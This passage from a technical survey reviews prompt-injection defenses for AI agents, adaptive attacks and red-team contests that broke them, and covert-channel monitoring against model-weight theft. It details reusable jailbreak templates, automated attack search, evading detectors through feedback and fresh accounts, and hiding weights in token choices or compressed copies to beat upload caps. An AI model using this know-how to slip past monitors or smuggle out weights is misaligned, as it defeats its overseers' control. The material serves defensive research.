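An agent can reveal a secret without sending it anywhere. For example, if it opens a public website only when a private file mentions a merger, the site's owner can learn from the visit that the merger is planned. FIDES's guarantee does not cover leaks through the order of tool calls, their timing or the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing all leaks through the choice of steps would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which would make most agents useless.

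These leaks are slow, which protects long secrets much better than short ones. If each run reveals one yes-or-no choice, stealing a random 128-bit key takes at least 128 runs, but learning whether a merger is planned takes only one.

Errors can reveal information in the same way. If a step fails only when a private file contains a certain word, an observer who notices that the next step never happened may infer that the word is there. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's restricted Python still lets errors change which instructions run and lets variables change type. Both make it harder to establish strong guarantees about information flow.

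#### Rules with gaps

A missing rule can leave a channel open even if the software works perfectly. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, average harm from the compromised model was 0.69 out of 10 with the complete policy. It rose to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 3.21 at 40%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent depends on correct policies and that malicious tool results could cause an update to loosen them. Progent's solver now detects any such loosening, which prevents it as long as the reviewer refuses the update. Progent still depends on correct policies, though, and the user's original request can also contain a mistake. In ToolFence's banking test, the full set of checks accepted unauthorized calls in only one task, where the user's request gave the attacker's account number as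 a new landlord's. No check on the number's source could detect this, because the number did come from the user.

### What the rules cost

Some tasks inevitably fail under these rules. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES labels the file as untrusted, so it blocks any payment the file calls for, even when the file is genuine, because a malicious file would have the same label.

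Someone also has to write the rules for these defenses. CaMeL needs a policy function for each sensitive tool, and FIDES needs labels for every data source. Progent and ToolFence use a language model to derive rules from the user's request, which saves work and tailors the rules to the task. ToolFence's developers still have to review each tool and mark its sensitive arguments in advance. Zhao and colleagues have the user confirm ClawGuard's rules before the agent calls its first tool, so the user makes the main decision before any malicious tool result has arrived. Unclear calls still trigger approval requests later.

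Approval requests are the least reliable part of these designs. In the Anthropic study that Willison cited, few testers refused even a clearly dangerous command. An attacker can also keep sending requests. A reviewer who catches 90% of malicious requests, independently each time, has an 88% chance of approving at least one of 20.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with a reviewer who initially catches 90% and becomes less careful as requests accumulate. With no rules in code to back up the reviewer, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. When the software refused everything after the first request in an episode, that rate fell to 17.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 99.5% to 95.4%. A cap on requests therefore makes persistence less useful, with a small loss in ordinary tasks completed.

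Review worked better under the strictest rule, where the software asked for approval when the agent had read untrusted text and was about to write a file or do anything more serious. The compromised model succeeded in 8.7% of episodes, down from 23.1%, and ordinary tasks averaged 0.57 approval requests each. Someone who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would see about 11 requests, which may be enough that people stop reading them. No human reviewer took part, so these results depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave.

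Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed user approval. With so few requests, users have a chance to read each one more carefully, but whether they would is unknown.

### How restoring usefulness reopens channels

When an agent refuses too many legitimate tasks, FIDES lets the developer loosen the policy to accept answers derived from untrusted text, provided their form is restricted enough. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight actions carries at most three, which is too little to hold an injected instruction. But one bit can still determine whether the agent makes a payment, and many such answers together can carry a long message. Restricting the information therefore doesn't limit the damage unless the policy also restricts what the agent may do with the answer.

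Progent relies on the approver to decide when to expand an agent's permissions. Automatically refusing every expansion gives the most security without human review, but an agent that discovers what it needs during the task may be unable to finish. Automatically approving every expansion lets the agent continue but gives up the guarantee. Progent is easiest to install as a proxy, which requires no changes to the agent's code but can't control tools built into the agent.

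In ToolFence's experiments on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, an agent that could receive new permissions during a task completed 44.3% of tasks under attack, compared with 35.8% for one that couldn't. The attacks were fixed, and their success rates were almost the same, at 5.1% and 4.8%. The long attacks in AgentLAB, however, gave the reviewing model plausible reasons to grant too much. ToolFence also stores the form of an approved permission, without the account numbers or other values, and reuses it in later sessions. This avoids about half the reviews, but a mistaken approval might be reused as well.

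Developers can recover some usefulness without giving an attacker more access. Stronger models make fewer mistakes with FIDES's variables. When the model checker rejects a CaMeL plan, Nikolaou and colleagues' software sends the planner the path that broke the rule so it can try again. For example, the planner might add a missing request for approval to a plan to disconnect a computer. The repair uses the user's request, the rejected plan and the rules, and happens before the agent has read any outside text.

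## Red-team contests and adaptive attackers

Researchers mostly tested CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and ToolFence with attacks written before their writers had seen the defense. Real attackers can study the defense first. A fixed test measures the average success rate over a list of old attack texts, but an attacker only needs the text most likely to succeed. That text can work almost every time even when the average is close to zero, because the list covers a tiny part of what someone could write.

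An adaptive attacker tries a text, sees what happens and revises it, which brings the measured success rate closer to the highest rate any text could achieve. The measured rate is still only a lower bound. A text that works 90% of the time proves that the defense is at least that weak, but an attacker who finds nothing may simply have given up too early.

If a developer limits attackers by closing a channel, p is zero for every text that would have to pass through it, so rewording the text doesn't help. The attacker has to look for another route. A good test of a limit would therefore let people change the route as well as the words.

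### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three add something to the prompt. Spotlighting marks text with delimiters, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds a safety prompt that a program optimized against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are detectors, separate models that scan text and block whatever looks malicious.

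The other two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the suspect text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, so MELON flags that text.

The researchers used three automated methods (gradients, reinforcement learning and search) and a human contest. Each automated method repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores the results and builds new texts from the promising ones. The researchers used gradients only against RPO, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. For reinforcement learning, they gave an attacker model the methods section of the paper describing the defense, let it make five attempts per session with feedback, and trained it on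 the scores. For search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model rated them from 1 to 10, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% against Circuit Breakers and in every tested case against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The table gives the search results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks used part of AgentDojo, and the query counts are medians over the scenarios where the search succeeded.

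| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
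| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Most of these defenses barely increased the number of queries an attack needed. MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search typically needed only seven more queries than it did with no defense. PIGuard did best. It withstood the search in 29% of scenarios and more than tripled the median number of queries in the rest, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by almost half.

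On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defense, so any of these products would have scored perfectly on that test without blocking anything. The search succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting, and 81% with Protect AI. Results varied a lot between runs of the search, so some of that difference may be luck.

Automated attackers can also inflate success rates by exploiting errors in the program that scores them. The attacker trained against StruQ raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defense. The researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

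### What the attacker learned from feedback

The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break each defense, not how much effort it would take, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They also let the search use the agent's output after each attempt and, when the target was a detector, the detector's confidence score. A stranger who emails somebody's AI assistant would normally see neither.

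With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded against the MELON defense 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it worked. Most of the attack's success therefore came from trying inputs and watching the results. A developer who keeps a defense's design secret but lets outsiders see how the agent responds is probably hiding the information that is less useful to attackers.

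### People against the search program

More than 500 people took part in the researchers' contest, which covered 10 models and five defenses and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for a tool result, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, and learned at the end whether the attack had worked. They did not know that some challenges included a defense.

People and the search program both attacked 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, but the search succeeded in only 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently while the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

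Success per attempt is a better measure of the effort an attack takes, though these numbers are erratic. MELON cut participants' success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking from 11.1% to 0.4%, which raises the average number of attempts per success from 9 to 250. But against GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. PromptGuard apparently made Gemini 2.5 Flash much easier to attack, raising the rate from 9.3% to 23.8%.

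A detector seems unlikely to help an attacker that much. The contest awarded more points for shorter attacks, so contestants had a reason to keep resubmitting versions of a text that already worked, which raises the success rate without making the agent any weaker. Each comparison also used only one scenario, so the drop with MELON may be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

### None of the twelve closed a channel

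All 12 defenses leave the attacker's channel in place, and none takes a tool away from the agent or restricts where data may go. Prompting and training leave all the text in front of the model and try to change how it responds. Detectors keep some text out, but they use a trained model to select it, so an attacker can search for wording that gets through.

The researchers excluded CaMeL and two similar designs, in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, the attack required a tool call the agent had not already chosen, so it would have been guaranteed to fail. They point out that such designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful, and they suggest testing them on tasks where the agent's actions depend partly on outside data.

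That would be a demanding test, because the attacks CaMeL permits change a value or misuse an action already in the plan. Until someone runs it, *The Attacker Moves Second* is strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors alone, but almost no evidence about how well limits hold up against determined people.

### The Gray Swan contest

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 464 participants, who succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. The organizers tested models with as little protection around them as possible and asked for any default vendor filters to be switched off. The spread in success rates across the 13 models, from 0.5% to 8.5%, therefore mostly reflects differences between the models themselves.

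The organizers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each began with a ready-made conversation in which the agent was already working on a user's task. The participant could fill in one marked spot, such as a message field in a tool's output, a comment in some code or an advertisement on a web page.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The models did not become harder to break as the contest went on, so an attacker who kept trying could keep succeeding at about the same rate. There were on average more than a dozen successes for each combination of model and scenario, so most repeated something a participant had already achieved. Steady growth in successes therefore doesn't mean that participants kept breaking new scenarios at a steady rate.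 Successes against Claude Opus 4.5 grew steadily even though 24 of its 37 scenarios stayed unbroken.

The prize money gives a rough idea of that price. The organizers paid $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt. At that rate, a success cost about $2 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and $30 against Opus 4.5. The true cost was higher, since many participants probably spent time worth more than they could expect to win. But it would have to be much higher to deter attackers motivated by money.

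An attacker can also reuse one discovery against many targets, so each attack takes less effort. One participant wrote a template that persuaded models they were inside a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Some of the steepest rises in successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 came when participants discovered such templates.

Attacks that broke strong models transferred well to other models. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the most robust model can therefore often break the others with little extra work, but practicing on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

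### What the rules gave participants and what they withheld

Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack. They also knew the exact tool call they had to cause, including its arguments, and could see which tools the agent had used so far. They could read the agent's response to a draft attack before deciding whether to submit the draft for judging. A real attacker would have to find out much of this separately, such as the internal ID of the email the agent is supposed to hide. Contestants also didn't risk getting caught, and that risk may be a large part of what deters real attackers.

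Other rules made the task harder. Participants had one fixed spot, one prescribed goal and one turn, while a real attacker can pick an easier goal or build up an attack over several messages. Most scenarios also required the agent to hide its actions from the user, though many real attackers wouldn't mind if the user discovered the data theft afterwards.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. This seems too strong. The extra information raises the rates, but the need for concealment and the many attempts by beginners lower them. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the results, and those participants' success rates would be a better guide to what an expert could do.

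The biggest obstacle to learning about limits on where an adversary may act from this contest is that each scenario fixed the spot where participants could attack. If a developer had closed that channel, participants would have scored zero in the scenario, and nobody would have found out whether they could get in through a tool description or a saved memory instead. In the matched comparison by Sakib and colleagues, the same text worked far better in one place than another on some models, which suggests that the freedom to choose where to attack could matter a great deal.

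### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its contests into a fixed benchmark, choosing 1,804 that worked well across models. Anthropic reports the results for Claude Fable 5.1 in its September 2026 system card. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. These tests left out Anthropic's injection detectors. They also used attacks that people had developed against other models, which makes them easier to resist than attacks written for Fable 5.1.

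The table compares the reported results for two earlier Claude models with the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Model | One attempt | Within 10, predicted | Within 10, reported | Within 15, predicted | Within 15, reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The prediction is too high every time. Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 5 within 10 attempts, but not the other gaps. For Fable 5, even a true rate of 0.55% would predict 7.9% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 can't be checked this way, because a rate that rounds to 0.1% could predict anything from 0.7% to 2.2%.

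As with Opus 4.5, this is probably because some targets are weaker than others. If target i has its own success rate pᵢ, the true chance of success within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all targets. This expression rises more slowly as pᵢ increases, so its average is lower than its value at the average rate.

The Fable 5 figures fit a very simple model in which each attempt has a 5.1% chance of succeeding against 12% of targets and no chance against the rest. This gives a success rate of 0.6% for one attempt, 4.9% within 10 and 6.5% within 15, as Anthropic reported. Under this model, the success rate would level off at 12%, whereas extrapolating from the 0.6% rate with the independent formula gives 45% within 100 attempts. Three rounded numbers can't establish that 88% of targets are safe, since a very low success rate on those targets would look the same after 15 attempts.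 But they do show that extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can be badly misleading.

An average success rate can also understate the risk, because it reflects how hard it is to find a working attack much better than how hard it is to reuse one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, those on the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. An attacker who finds a text that works in testing and then sends it to a thousand similar agents might therefore compromise hundreds of them, even if the average text works only once in a thousand attempts.

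### A trained attacker

Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on the 40 coding scenarios that Shade had trained on. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the original version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic turned on its probes for injected instructions, those figures fell to 2.05% and 18.

Nine scenarios thus survived 200 attempts each without probes. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would survive with probability (1 − 0.0926)^200, or about four in a billion. Differences between the scenarios must explain much of this. If the true success rate for a scenario is 0.1%, for example, an attacker fails 200 times in a row 82% of the time. The attempts may also resemble one another. An attacker trained to use certain tricks will tend to repeat them, and if they don't suit a scenario,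 200 attempts may be equivalent to only a few independent ones.

Nine scenarios survived the first attacker mainly because it ran out of attacks to try, not necessarily because they were safe. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and broke 38 of the same 40 scenarios, including at least seven of those nine.

The probes reduced the success rate by a similar factor against both attackers, about 4.5 for the original and 4.4 for the stronger one. The effect on cost was quite different:

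| Attacker on Fable 5.1 | Attempts per success, no probes | Attempts per success, probes on | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, probes on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Shade | 11 | 49 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | 1.8 | 7.8 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The probes added 38 attempts per success against the original attacker and kept it from succeeding within 200 attempts in 13 scenarios. They added six attempts per success against the stronger attacker and protected two scenarios. A filter that lets through a fixed share of attacks protects much less once the attacks that get through almost always succeed.

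#### An older model behind the newer one

Most of the coding figures for Fable 5.1 describe a different model, because an older model answers any request flagged by one of Anthropic's classifiers for cybersecurity or biology misuse. In the test with the original Shade, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Every successful attack went through a fallback, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, which accounted for all the successful attacks. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 attacks that it handled.

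The classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a powerful model, so substituting a weaker one is reasonable for that purpose. But the substitution gives prompt injection attackers an easier target. It resembles the hidden-reasoning attack that Panfilov and colleagues found, where an older model weakened the protection of a newer one. The direct results probably overstate Fable 5.1's robustness somewhat, since the requests that reached it looked less like hacking. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

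#### Which kind of agent is weakest

Which kind of task is most vulnerable depends on who is attacking. Participants in the Gray Swan contest did best against agents that call tools. On the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer, but Shade succeeded far more often in coding.

| Test | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contest, 13 models, per attempt | 4.82% | 2.51% | 3.13% |
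| Fixed attacks on Fable 5.1, within 15 attempts | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Original Shade on Fable 5.1, per attempt | Not tested | 9.26% | 0.07% |

Part of the reversal comes from the fallback, which handled nearly all the coding requests in the Shade test but only 10% of the computer-use requests. The attackers and scenarios also differed. Still, a developer who saw only the fixed benchmark would have concluded that coding was nearly solved and concentrated on computer use.

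Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test the company published. Anthropic upgraded Fable again in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Gains from training and gains from limits

An agent may become harder to attack because the developer trained the model better, added a filter or closed a channel. Telling these causes apart requires changing one at a time.

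There is fairly good evidence that training affects how well a model resists attack. Vendors' filters were off in the Gray Swan contest, yet attackers' success rates still differed seventeenfold between models. General ability does not seem to explain the difference. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers attribute the differences in resistance to the model family and its training.

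*The Attacker Moves Second* includes a more controlled comparison, because MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training against injection. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%. The search still succeeded 96% of the time, down from 100%, but the median number of queries rose from 14 to 37. Adding the PIGuard filter raised the median to 93 and lowered the success rate to 64%. Together, training and filtering made attacks take several times as many queries, but the agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57% for plain Llama.

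Anthropic's tests with and without probes isolate the effect of a filter in the same way, but there is no equivalent test for limits. In the closest one, browser agents faced 10 attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently, since one examines incoming data and the other outgoing actions. That argument is more plausible here than it would be for two detectors reading the same text, because wording that hides an instruction does not necessarily make the resulting action look harmless.

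Anthropic published no result for the tool-call classifier alone, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from restricting actions and how much from scanning text. The attacks had also been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Even a test of the classifier alone would not test a strict limit, because the classifier is itself a trained model.

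A contest could directly measure how much such limits hinder attackers, without much new infrastructure. The organizers would give participants several channels into the same agent, such as web pages, tool descriptions and shared files, and let them choose which to use. They would close one channel for a random half of the participants, keep the model, goals and prizes the same, and compare how many attempts and hours each group needed per success. If both groups needed about the same amount of work, the limit would have done little more than shift attacks to the remaining channels.

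## Whether limits make attacks easier to detect

A limit that attackers eventually get past may still be worth having if they get caught on the way. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s and alerts the defender with probability d, and the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens. An attempt settles nothing only if it neither succeeds nor raises an alarm, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − d). It therefore settles the matter with probability 1 − (1 − s)(1 − d), or s + d − sd. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is the share of these deciding attempts that succeed:

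s / (s + d − sd).

| Situation | s | d | Attacker succeeds before getting caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Closer monitoring | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Tighter limit | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| Attacker has practiced elsewhere | 50% | 10% | 91% |

When s, the chance that an attempt works, is small, the attacker's overall chance of success depends almost entirely on the ratio of s to d, the chance that an attempt is noticed. Making attacks ten times less likely to work therefore helps the defender as much as making them ten times easier to notice. If d is zero, the attacker always succeeds eventually, and a limit that only forces more attempts just delays that success.

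The formula assumes that s and d stay constant, that attempts are independent, and that an alarm stops the attacker for good. It also counts an attempt that both succeeds and raises an alarm as a success. That is right for stolen data, which nobody can take back, but too pessimistic for a payment that a bank can reverse.

Attackers have two obvious ways around detection. They can practice where nobody is watching, on a copy of the system or a similar model, so that most of their failures happen offline and they arrive with a high s, as in the table's last row. They can also open new accounts. With s at 1% and d at 10%, one account succeeds 9% of the time, but ten accounts used one after another succeed at least once 62% of the time. On average, the attacker loses about ten accounts per success. Detection then hinders the attacker by forcing them to replace accounts, which is hard if each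 account requires a verified identity but takes almost no effort if it requires only an email address.

### The price of a flagged query

Researchers who attack classifiers usually count every query equally when they measure an attack's efficiency. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argued that this is a poor measure for systems that look for malware or harmful content, because only flagged queries can lead to slower service or a suspended account. They found that existing attacks triggered many flags, and designed new ones that triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer. Some of the new attacks needed moderately more queries in total, and others needed far more.

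*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even these stealthier attacks trigger a few hundred flags, which is more than enough to alert a defender. Whether that stops the attack depends on how the defender responds to flags. If each flag has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who needs 300 flagged queries finishes on a single account only 5% of the time, compared with 74% if the chance is 0.1%. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adds that the stealthy attacks can need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, so a defender who ignores flags might still notice the volume.

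The same question arises with the classifiers that screen requests to commercial chatbots. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports automated attacks on two companies' classifiers. One attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, and the other cost about $210 and took 800,000. The attacks used accounts that were exempt from bans, which repeated flags would probably have triggered on ordinary accounts. Query fees of a few hundred dollars deter hardly anyone, so account bans are most of the defense against this kind of attack.

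### Slowing a leak that cannot be stopped

Some channels have to stay open because the system is useless without them. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Even if the program is forbidden to write files or send messages, it can encode data in the bill, which the owner has to receive. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program on the same machine can read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called this second kind of route, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel.

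Total isolation would prevent every leak, but Lampson considered it impractical. Instead, the customer could dictate everything the program puts into these channels, for example by working out the bill in advance. The operating system would have to enforce this, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Since that may be inefficient, Lampson suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage could just limit how much the channel can carry. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 comment on the problem that closing covert channels completely seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

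A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, measured here in bits per use. If the sender picks one of n options and the receiver always sees which one, the capacity is log₂ n. Suppose an agent can't compose its own web addresses but may open any of 26 fixed links on an attacker's site. This is roughly the arrangement that let Claude's web-fetching tool leak personal details. Each visit carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, which is enough for one letter. A random 20-letter secret contains about 94 bits, so leaking it takes 20 visits. If the site may offer only two links, each visit carries one bit, and leaking the same secret takes about 94 visits.

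Limiting the number of links matters more when the defender is watching for visits. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each visit, the attacker gets the whole secret out unnoticed 36% of the time with 26 links, but less than 1% of the time with two. An alarm may still come too late to help much, because after ten visits with 26 links the attacker already has half the letters. If the secret is a random password, about 140 trillion possibilities remain, but half the letters of a person's name may be enough to guess the rest.

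### Hiding a model's weights in its answers

A model's weights are a far larger secret, which gives the defender an advantage. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has taken over a server that runs a company's model. The company can't stop the server from sending answers to customers. At many points in an answer, several next tokens would look natural, so the attacker can encode a piece of the weights in the choice among them. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. A filter that looks for strange text won't catch this, because the answers look natural.

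The defense relies on the server choosing tokens with random-looking numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. Given the same prompt, model and seed, an honest server should choose the same tokens again. The company therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server reruns a random sample. It can score all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which takes considerably less computation than generating the answer.

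In practice, reruns don't match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations changes with the load on the server. A near-tie between two tokens can therefore go either way. In the experiments, this left the next token undetermined about 2% of the time. The verifier estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token and treats the unlikely ones as suspect. To avoid detection, an attacker has to choose tokens that rounding errors could explain. If the verifier would accept m different tokens at some point, that token can carry at most log₂ m hidden bits, and none if m is 1.

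For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that this leaves less than 0.5% of the hidden capacity, with a false-positive rate below 1%. That slows the theft more than 200-fold. If the model takes up one terabyte and the servers send out a terabyte a day, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and it may be out of date by then. A real attacker would probably get less capacity, since the calculation assumes perfect use of every acceptable token. But one who picks prompts that produce unusually many near-ties might get more than the test prompts allowed.

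The guarantee holds only if the intruder does not control the verification server, alter the logs, predict which answers the company will check, or have another way to send data out, such as the timing of the answers. Someone who can take over one server may be able to take over the next, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verifier on separate equipment, largely disconnected from the rest of the network.

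#### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave each company to decide how many suspect tokens should trigger an alarm, which turns out to be difficult. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one token that differed from the rerun. They also tried raising the alarm at the first token that the earlier classifier rated "dangerous", its most serious category. Against an attacker who did not know the seed, this rule missed every attack and raised a false alarm on every stream of honest answers. It missed the attacks because the attacker used only tokens the model ranked highly, which the classifier rated "suspicious" rather than "dangerous". The false alarms occurred because rounding errors sometimes produced a low-ranked token in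 honest traffic.

Their own monitor keeps a running score, starting at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that a near-tie doesn't easily explain, and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ is a weight that the monitor sets using only earlier answers. In honest traffic the multiplier averages at most 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. A theorem from 1939 then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for error in q raises the bound on false alarms to 1%. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a near-tie.

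When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. It raised no alarms on honest streams. An attacker who knows the seed can avoid detection much better by hiding data only in near-ties, but this sends the data more slowly.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
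| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The monitor did badly on the last two models because their honest answers already contain many mismatches, which make an attack harder to notice. Even so, an attacker can only leak data slowly without being detected. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens, or nearly three years of output for a company that sends out a terabyte of text a day (assuming four bytes per token). This defense protects weights because they are large, but it does very little for short secrets on the same server. A 128-bit encryption key would leak in about 4,200 tokens, or a few pages of text.

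The false-alarm guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble those used for calibration. If customers start asking different things, or the software that runs the model changes, honest traffic could look suspicious until the company recalibrates the monitor.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

A simpler measure is to cap how much data can leave the servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* pointed out that model weights are much larger than most things defenders protect, such as emails or source code. A low enough cap could therefore make stealing them infeasible, even for an attacker who fully controls the servers, and such a cap is relatively simple to enforce.

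Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its report *Activating ASL3 Protections*, it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the model weights. Security systems can detect unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. Anthropic says it aims to set the limits so low that an intruder would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It described the controls as a work in progress and gave no figure for the limit. It also reported that setting them up forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect other problems.

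A company can't set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. A reader commenting on the paper estimates that the weights and one data center's daily output are each 1 to 10 terabytes, which leads to a similar conclusion. But a thief who used the whole allowance would block customers' answers, and thousands of failed requests would reveal the theft. To stay hidden, the thief has to use only the spare capacity or hide the weights in real answers, where the verification server can look for them.

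The proposed remedy is to compress the text before it leaves, which lets the company lower the cap without cutting anyone off. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an attacker who also compresses the weights before smuggling them out. If the thief would accept a somewhat worse copy a tenth of the size, the 200 days in the earlier example become 20. Any estimate of how long a cap delays a theft should therefore use the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, not the size of the original file.

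### Splitting the data

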